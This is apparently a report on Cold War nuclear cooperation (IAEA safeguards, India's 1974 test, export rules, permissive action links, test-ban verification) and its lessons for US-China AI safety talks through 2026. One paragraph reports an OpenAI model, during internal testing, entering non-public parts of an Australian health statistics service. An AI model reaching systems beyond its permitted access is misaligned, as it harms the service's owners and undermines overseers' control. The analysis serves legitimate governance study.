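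The new agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), took longer to set up. Countries approved it unanimously in October 1956, and it began work the next year, as Milestone Documents' *Atoms for Peace Speech* recounts. It had to both promote nuclear power and discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. The bank of nuclear material never became important, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Both superpowers belonged to the agency from the start, but in its first years the Soviet Union sided with India and other countries that found inspections intrusive. It began to support inspections in about 1963.

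### Access in return for safeguards

Under the bargain that developed, a country could import nuclear technology if it promised to use it peacefully and let others verify this through checks known as safeguards. A 1957 National Security Council report, quoted in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), argued that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

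Safeguards work much like an audit. A country declares what nuclear material it has and keeps records of what comes in and goes out. IAEA inspectors compare the records with what they find:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships 880. It should have 120 left. If inspectors find 118, either 2 kilograms are missing or a measurement is wrong. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a country needs for one bomb.

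Inspectors find this easiest at a reactor, where they can count fuel assemblies and use seals and cameras between visits. At a reprocessing plant, the plutonium is in liquids and powders. If the plant in the example could measure its yearly receipts only to within 1 per cent, the error could be 9 kilograms, more than enough for a bomb.

The method also depends on what the country declares. Early safeguards covered only equipment and material that a supplier had provided subject to inspection, so a country could run an uninspected plant next to an inspected one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. But inspectors still concentrated on declared sites until after the Gulf War of 1991, when they discovered how much Iraq had hidden.

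The two superpowers did not have to open their own weapons plants to the IAEA. As with smallpox, outsiders mainly checked other countries, which made it much easier for the rivals to agree.

### India's reactor

In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, as foreign aid. The United States agreed in 1956 to supply heavy water, which the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. The IAEA did not yet exist. The Canadian agreement said India would use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only" (quoted in Abraham and Ramana), but provided for very little checking that it did. CIRUS started up in 1960.

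India argued, as the United States had during the Antarctic negotiations, that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. But a device for peaceful explosions works the same way as a bomb. In 1970 the State Department told India that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use. India disagreed, and it had not signed the NPT.

The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, records several warning signs before India's nuclear test. India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production in about 1970, and the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, then warned India directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could easily divert enough plutonium for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing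 losses, which is the weakness of the audit method described above. That June, a Japanese diplomat told the Americans that India had decided on a test and would hold it in the Thar Desert. In August, an American intelligence estimate put the chances that India had decided to test at roughly even. Interest then faded, and five months before the test the American embassy thought an early one less likely than in previous years.

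India exploded its device in the Thar Desert on 18 May 1974. That day Schneider (1974), a State Department official, reviewed India's statements about its nuclear policy in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* and told the American ambassador that Indian officials had spoken only of studies and had not said what India would do. Schneider added, "We find no dissimulation here." India had kept to its own reading of a vague promise, and the suppliers had continued to help even though India openly read the promise differently than they did.

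### Washington and Moscow write export rules

After India's nuclear test, Canada cut off its supply of reactor fuel and equipment to India, and the Soviet Union supplied them instead. Moscow had quietly discouraged the test, but it valued its friendship with India too much to criticise the test afterwards.

They found it easier to cooperate on preventing the next case. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had shown little interest in the NPT. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how he changed course after the test. In August 1974 he decided to bring the main exporters together and to approach Moscow and Paris first. By December the Soviet Union had agreed to come. France, an American ally, had not, because it feared looking like part of a "cartel" that kept poorer countries down. West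 Germany would not come without France.

Seven countries met secretly in London in April 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They broadly agreed that buyers should promise not to use their imports to make any nuclear explosive, according to Elliott and Lodal's memorandum in *Follow-on Nuclear Suppliers Conference*. This closed the gap that India had used. Under guidelines that followed that autumn, suppliers would export items on a "trigger list", such as reactors and heavy water, only under IAEA safeguards, and would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

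Canada also wanted buyers to accept safeguards on everything nuclear they had, including what they built themselves. France refused, and Kissinger had promised that the group would decide by consensus. In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union jointly drafted a rule similar to Canada's proposal, and most delegations except the French supported it, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023).

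The superpowers had several reasons to agree. Both already had bombs and neither wanted more countries to get them, so the rules gave neither an advantage. The rules required checks on buyers but not on the superpowers' own secrets. Export control is also close to a weakest-link good, because one careless supplier can equip a country that all the others have refused. Washington therefore had a reason to include the Soviet Union.

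The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 and resumed only in the 1990s, after the discoveries in Iraq. It then adopted the full safeguards rule, though it later made an exception for India. Stewart (2025) argues in *Finally a functional regime* that the group was incomplete until the 1990s. India's 1974 nuclear test had a quicker effect on the NPT. O'Mahoney (2020) finds that it spurred on the treaty's American and Canadian supporters, and Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified within two years.

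### Did sharing slow or speed the spread of weapons?

Political scientists disagree about whether peaceful nuclear help led to more bombs. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. On this view, suppliers who wanted friends or influence gave countries skills they could later use for weapons.

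Miller argues that nuclear power programmes also make it politically harder to build a bomb, because they attract spies and inspectors and depend on foreign fuel that suppliers can cut off. In the 1970s the United States stopped or restricted proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Countries seeking a bomb could attract less attention by going without a power programme, as Israel and North Korea did.

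Miller counted how often countries began to pursue weapons between 1954 and 2000. The numbers of cases below are worked out from his percentages.

| What counts as a nuclear power programme | Yearly chance with a programme | Yearly chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% (1 case in 592 country-years) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |

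The answer reverses depending on the definition used, and it rests on very few cases. After Miller controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with reactors operating or under construction had about 40 per cent higher odds of pursuing weapons, but the difference was far from statistically significant. This is good evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence that there was no effect.

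The two studies also differ in scope. Fuhrmann counts agreements of every kind, including those for research reactors and training, while Miller deliberately leaves out research reactors because he is studying the effects of building power stations. Atoms for Peace largely spread research reactors, and India's plutonium came from one. Fuhrmann's result therefore bears more directly on the original programme, while Miller's is more relevant to the later trade in power stations, when suppliers had stricter rules. One difficulty with Fuhrmann's finding is that a government already thinking about a bomb has an extra reason to seek civilian help.

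Sharing nuclear technology probably made bombs technically easier to build, and conditions on the sharing probably offset some of this where suppliers enforced them. In India's case, suppliers had hardly any conditions to enforce. Nobody can say how many countries would have built bombs if the superpowers had shared nothing, since determined governments could also work in secret.

### What AI researchers take from the two plans

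Writers on AI governance cite both the IAEA and the Baruch Plan, the latter mostly as a warning. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and test whether they met safety standards. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, concludes that governments resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), by the blogger Signore Galilei, suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Nuclear history supports this up to a point, since the IAEA and the export rules came about after the proposed monopoly had failed, but they did not stop either superpower from building thousands of weapons.

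Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more mixed lesson from the American plan of 1946. It showed that radical plans can win serious support when a new technology frightens people, but some supporters will be cynical and many will change their minds. They warn that this was a single episode and that AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. AI is already worth a great deal commercially, so limits on it cost more. Its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city, and a dangerous AI project is harder for outsiders to detect than a nuclear test. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, and nobody knows of a similar point for AI. They thought in 2021 that other differences favored cooperation, because today's great powers know more about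 each other than the superpowers did and have less directly opposed interests.

The comparison with safeguards is also weak because model weights can be copied. Inspectors can notice when plutonium leaves a plant because the plant's stock shrinks, but copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched, so an audit would show no loss. Chips and online access to models are closer parallels to the nuclear bargain, because inspectors can count chips and a provider can cut off access as a supplier cuts off fuel.

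Open-weight models also give suppliers less time to react. India exploded its device fourteen years after CIRUS started up, and it first had to separate the plutonium and design an explosive. Its suppliers had years to notice and object, though they used that time badly. A country that downloads an open-weight model can start using the model's dangerous capabilities, if it has any, the same day.

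## Nuclear safety devices and joint test measurement: sharing safety with an adversary

The two superpowers had reasons to share knowledge about nuclear weapons as well as reactors. Each was safer if nobody on the other side could set off a bomb without orders, and each wanted to know how large the other's test explosions were. But helping a rival secure its weapons or measure test explosions might reveal how one's own weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues cite both kinds of sharing as precedents for cooperation on AI safety.

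### What a permissive action link does

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *What is a PAL?*, by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, pieces together the public record and quotes the basic design from a 1961 American memorandum. A receiver deep inside the weapon interrupts the circuits that arm it, and completes them only when an operator connects from outside and sends the right code. Other devices guard against accidents such as fires and plane crashes, but the link has to resist a thief who has time to work on the weapon.

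The United States first wanted the links because allied forces had access to its nuclear weapons. American inspectors in Germany and Turkey found allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with working American bombs. At one airfield the only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission, and the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make a "psychotic" attempt to fire one. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy links for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, as the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records.

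Early links were fairly easy to bypass because engineers had just attached them to the weapon's wiring. Designers later buried them inside the weapon, and some added a protective skin that ruins the weapon if anyone breaks through it. On later models, too many wrong codes disable the bomb until the factory rebuilds it. These changes made the locks harder to share, because explaining a lock built into the bomb reveals more about the bomb than explaining a simple one.

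### What Washington told Moscow

Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs for the links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. This probably overstates what happened. Kennedy's order concerned NATO's weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed the links in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Soviet officials could read the speech and learn that the links existed and what they were for, but it did not include engineering drawings.

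Bellovin dates the first approach to the Soviet Union later, to 1971, citing a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force. He reports that the Soviets weren't interested and relied on people watching other people. The two dates are compatible if Washington publicised the idea in 1962 and made a direct offer only later. A former Soviet general has implied that his country had technical controls at some point, but Bellovin does not trace them to American help.

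The safest conclusion is that Washington shared the idea and its purpose in the 1960s, and perhaps some general principles. Even that could have helped a country with good engineers. The United States didn't need to verify anything, because Moscow had promised nothing in return. Americans would be safer if the Soviets installed locks, and the United States had lost very little if they didn't. The episode is a precedent for giving safety knowledge to a rival, but it doesn't show how to check that the rival uses it.

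### Why the United States helped some rivals and not others

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). The United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with Russia after the Cold War. It withheld permissive action links from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around the turn of the century. The United States had some interest in preventing an accident or an unauthorised launch in all four cases, which means this interest alone cannot explain why it shared the technology in only two of them.

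Ding argues that sharing depended on how much of the know-how a country could pass on without revealing weapon design. A government can share a simple device by describing its principle. A complex device involves practical knowledge that engineers acquire by working on it, so the recipient needs long conversations with the people who built it, who may reveal secrets in the process. Sharing complex technology therefore depends much more on trust between the two countries' scientists, which takes years to build. American and Russian weapons scientists had already worked together on measuring nuclear tests by the time Russia needed help in the 1990s.

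The part of this explanation about trust fits China less well, because American and Chinese scientists already knew each other. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began scientific cooperation after their political opening in the early 1970s and soon extended it to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn from a country that was ahead in every area. That imbalance could have discouraged Washington from sharing, since China stood to learn more from any exchange than the United States did. The United States was also investigating alleged Chinese nuclear espionage in the late 1990s, which would have made sharing politically difficult however simple the device was.

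With only four cases, it is hard to separate the effects of the technology's complexity from those of the politics of the time. The Soviet case is also weak evidence if Washington did little more than publicise an idea. Bellovin questions whether the links reveal as much as governments fear. He found nothing in the public record to support the theory that their design reveals the weapon's design, though he thinks the tamper-resistant skin may be more sensitive. Much of the record is still secret, so his finding casts doubt on Ding's explanation but does not refute it. Officials' beliefs about what a device would reveal may have mattered more than the device's true sensitivity.

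Ding's argument applies fairly directly to AI, since a safety method that can be explained in a page is easier to share than one that requires access to a company's engineers. Drawing on the same history, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that risk management procedures and incident reporting may be safer subjects for cooperation than technical work, because safety work can also improve capabilities. It also recommends contact between experts now, in case governments need to cooperate later.

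### The dispute over 150 kilotons

Unlike the links, limits on nuclear testing required each side to make a promise it might gain by breaking. The superpowers stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a ban, but they had no agreed way to verify one. In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) lists uncertainty about verification among the problems in the talks, along with domestic pressure to resume testing and the wish to win over public opinion. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

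In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield (explosive energy) of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the choice of limit had little to do with verification. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the figure because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, but the highest one interfered least with American weapons work.

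Both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976, but the United States did not ratify the treaty. The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, which would have made later measurements much more accurate. But they had to exchange this data only once the treaty was ratified, and some senators were reluctant to ratify it because they doubted the measurements. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

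Seismologists estimate a yield from the waves that an explosion sends through the Earth. They average the magnitudes recorded at many stations and apply a formula of this form:

*magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction*

The constants *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield, which for the Americans were mostly in Nevada. The site correction allows for differences in the ground. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, while the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them better, so a Soviet explosion looks larger than a Nevada explosion of the same yield. American scientists had seen this effect in their own tests. In 1965 the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

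When the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit, the Carter administration complained privately and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that the yield estimates needed a correction for the test site's geology, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ground made Soviet explosions look three times too large. Because the seismic magnitude scale is logarithmic, half the correction would still leave them looking √3, or about 1.7, times too large, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 260.

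The American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s. Van der Vink and Paine report that with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain.

Officials also misdescribed that error. They put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which means 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600. A government planning to cheat could not choose the direction of the error. But this applies only to random errors. A wrong site correction would distort every Soviet test in the same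 direction, which is why data on known yields were valuable.

### Two ways to measure an explosion

Seismologists could reduce the random error by using several kinds of seismic wave. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is *K* raised to the power 1/√*n*. With *K* = 2, two methods reduce the factor to about 1.6 and three to about 1.5. Some of the additional waves are hard to record from far away, so seismologists could combine methods much better with stations inside the Soviet Union.

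President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. Analysts estimate the yield from that rate and the properties of the rock.

| | Seismic stations | CORRTEX |
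|---|---|---|
| Position | Outside the country, or inside it for better results | About ten metres from the bomb |
| Uncertainty | A factor of 2 in the 1970s, and potentially about 1.3 with known yields and stations inside the country | A factor of 1.3, according to the Reagan administration, for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock |
| What the host must allow | Foreign instruments on its territory, if any | Foreign technicians at the test, and details of how it has placed the bomb |
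| Unannounced tests | Can detect them | Cannot detect them |

CORRTEX was less direct than its supporters suggested. An error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable could change the estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depended on which few milliseconds of data the analysts used. For an American explosion of 62 kilotons in granite, one choice gave an average of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60. The analysts knew which to use because of earlier tests in similar rock, but they had less experience with Soviet rock.

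People disagreed about whether seismic measurement, the older method, was good enough. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, reported that remote seismic techniques did not measure yields accurately enough to verify the treaty. In 1988 Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement. The two positions are compatible, because American seismologists lacked calibration and stations inside the Soviet Union.

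Van der Vink and Paine believe the Reagan administration favoured CORRTEX partly to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs advance notice of a test, so it would be useless under such a ban. Both worked for organisations involved in seismic monitoring and wanted a complete ban. But they can cite Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988, just after leaving office as a Pentagon official, that government officials who opposed a ban saw the method's limitations as virtues.

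### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

While the governments argued, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 to install three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to measure at first. But their installation showed that the Soviet government would accept American instruments close to one of its most secret sites.

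This was new evidence about what a treaty could require, though the idea was older. In 1979 the United States had proposed putting an American seismic station at Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted. Washington withdrew the offer because of the technology export controls it imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the proposal while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

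The private project could go ahead because neither government had to concede anything about the treaty first. Once the project had shown American universities that Moscow would allow stations, their seismology consortium negotiated a larger network with the Soviet Academy, and the US Geological Survey joined the programme in April 1988. A comparable number of stations in the United States sent data to the Soviet Union. But private scientists could not give either government the official yields it needed to calibrate its measurements, or get foreigners admitted to a weapons test.

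### One explosion in each country

In 1987 specialists from both countries' nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats settle the dispute. The negotiators decided to try the rival methods on real explosions. In May 1988 the foreign ministers signed an agreement for a Joint Verification Experiment, with one test in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, both sides would take on-site measurements at each test. It was the first time scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together.

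The Nevada test took place on 17 August. Press reports put the two CORRTEX readings at about 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, although American officials insisted that the explosion had been below it. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans had called unreliable, measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The higher CORRTEX reading was only 16 per cent above that, well within the method's claimed uncertainty, so CORRTEX had not failed. But the Americans now had to argue that a reading slightly above the limit does not prove a violation, an argument they had been unwilling to accept for Soviet tests.

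The Soviet test followed on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated its yield from seismic waves as 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They took this as further evidence that the Soviet Union had respected the limit. Their uncertainty factor was 1.28 at 68 per cent confidence, or about 1.6 at the 95 per cent level that officials normally used. The comparison was a fair test of their formula, which they had worked out beforehand, but one close match cannot show that the methods would always agree so well.

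The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of its experimental explosion and five earlier tests. Van der Vink and Paine say that the Soviet government was willing to publish these figures but that the American government refused, and a lawsuit to obtain them failed. American seismologists outside the government therefore could not check data that the two rivals had shared.

Some participants thought the personal contact mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. These recollections come from people who were proud of the work, but the contact did continue during the negotiations in Geneva and led to much wider cooperation between the laboratories.

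### The protocol that followed

The Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in September 1990, and it was ratified on 11 December, sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. The new verification rules allowed on-site measurement. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), they also provided for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the treaty was the first under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share data on their testing programmes.

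The 1988 experiment succeeded where the original treaty had failed partly because each government let the other measure a real explosion before they settled the rules. They could then use the results to write those rules, whereas the 1974 negotiators had left the exchange of calibration data until after ratification. Either side could also have withdrawn after the two tests without having accepted permanent inspections.

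But joint measurement did not create the political will. Relations had improved since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and a Soviet official later told Paine that Moscow went along with the American approach to testing to avoid endangering agreements on other weapons. Both countries also gave up little by accepting the limit. They had tested larger warheads before it took effect, and between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

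McDonnell warns against inspections that become a way of collecting intelligence. CORRTEX came close to this, because a more accurate reading required the host to reveal more about its test setup. Seismic stations reveal much less about a weapon. By 1993 the network that grew out of the private project was operating at eleven sites across the former Soviet Union, and its organisers planned about twenty.

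## United States and China: working together on AI safety

Scientists in the United States and China work together on AI much more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers in the two countries collaborate with each other more than those in any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' main foreign partner, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Companies have also cooperated. For example, in 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, a Microsoft laboratory in China, introduced deep residual networks, which made much deeper neural networks practical to train. The two governments first held official talks on AI in 2024.

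### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to talks on AI in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The White House said afterward that American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Officials had planned further rounds, but none took place before Biden left office.

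The talks probably stalled because each side mainly wanted to discuss something the other would not negotiate about. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it explicitly designed these controls to protect its lead in AI. It regarded them as a matter of national security. China had little reason to discuss AI safety with a government that was trying to limit its access to the technology.

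Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an agreement to also keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the published statement did not include that. These systems include the sensors that detect an attack, the software that interprets their data and the links that carry orders. A country could use AI in all of them and still leave the decision to its president.

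Both governments gave up little by making the Lima statement, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The statement also included no means of verification. Even a country that kept its word might give an officer only two minutes to approve whatever a computer recommended, and its rival would have no way of knowing.

### The September 2026 agreement

Xi and Biden's successor, Donald Trump, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments now discussed AI as part of the trade negotiations. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Bessent wanted more transparency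 between the world's two leading AI powers. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The dispute over those controls, which had dominated the Geneva talks, remained unsettled.

China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One advantage of using the trade track is that the officials already knew each other, since this was the eighth round. But it also ties AI safety to a relationship that could easily deteriorate. At the September summit, the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum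 on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Both governments published summaries after the summit, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI. Both describe the same plan, in which the countries would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not adopt the term. The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while China promised it "in" November.

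The difference in names is probably harmless, since the White House uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. But researchers normally use the word for systems far more capable than people. If officials read it that way, they could disagree about whether to use the channel for an accident with an ordinary model.

### Who answers, and what counts as an incident?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary did not list these subjects, and Beijing had not publicly agreed to them.

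A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient should do next. They had not announced a date for the November session either. A photo caption in the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's 24 November article for the Chinese outlet Caixin (Abiri 2026, *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?*) still described the session as planned for that month. It is unclear whether the session took place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted that meeting as the session.

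An incident in June 2026 shows why the missing details matter. During internal training and testing, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, its technicians would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably have suspected spies. The American government could have corrected them only if OpenAI had told it about the incident, and officials had judged the incident serious enough to report and known whom to contact.

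Even then, Beijing might not have believed them, because a government caught spying could send the same message. A warning is more convincing if it includes details the recipient can check, such as when the model connected and from which addresses. But those details may reveal how the company runs its tests. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for when to notify and how to respond, either side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

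The alerts of the International Geophysical Year worked smoothly in 1957 partly because nobody was to blame for a solar flare. But an AI alert would often mean admitting that a company in the sender's own country had failed. Some governments hid smallpox cases for similar reasons. The United States and China could make reporting easier by agreeing in advance on a fixed list of events to report, so that sending a warning becomes a routine obligation. They could also agree not to publish the warnings they receive.

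### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the summit that day, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

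These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xi was talking about coordination between two countries and Trump was objecting to rules for the whole world. A government can reject a global regulator and still want a hotline with its main rival. But Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That objection would apply to a bilateral limit as much as to a global one.

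The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's remark, as Xinhua reported it, was more general and did not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

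If both governments mean it, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because Bessent's description fits a human who approves each strike, one who chooses a target area and leaves the rest to a drone, or one who just switches the system on. A rival watching the drone could not tell which of these the human had done.

### Four risks in four areas

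Governments that want to go beyond warnings must choose what to work on. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical work in which countries already cooperate or experts have urged them to. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

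The table condenses how they apply their four risks of cooperating with a rival to each area.

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms known properties | Avoidable if both sides already know what is being claimed | Possible, since inspectors may see hardware and security systems | Possible, through a hidden flaw that lets a country fake compliance |
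| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal where knowledge is shared | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | Not directly, though states may bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, but perhaps a small addition to existing tools | Possible, but partners can more easily notice misuse of a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Possible, through backdoors or misuse of computing power |
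| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when developers compete for higher scores | Possible if testers share ways to bring out dangerous abilities | Likely for subjects such as cyberattack, unlikely for bias | Low for a shared set of questions, higher if partners get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas for cooperation. Both deal mostly with what the parties already know. In their example, an evaluator might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model, while a verifier needs to learn only whether the developer's claim to have used a particular data set is true. The Open Skies Treaty similarly restricts what observers can learn by limiting their sensors.

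Another advantage of protocols is that neither side needs access to the other's systems. Developers on both sides have already made safety commitments. Several companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Officials could compare the two sets and agree on what a good safety framework should contain. The main danger is that countries use international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese companies have done this in telecommunications, but regard such misuse as the exception.

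The case for working together on verification is weaker than the case for working together on protocols. The authors acknowledge that joint work on verification could expose secrets and allow sabotage, which are two of the four risks. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws, so that hidden weaknesses are more likely to be discovered. Research on verification may still be fairly safe, even if the inspections it is meant for would be very intrusive, because American and Chinese engineers could design a device for measuring computing power without either country allowing it into a data centre.

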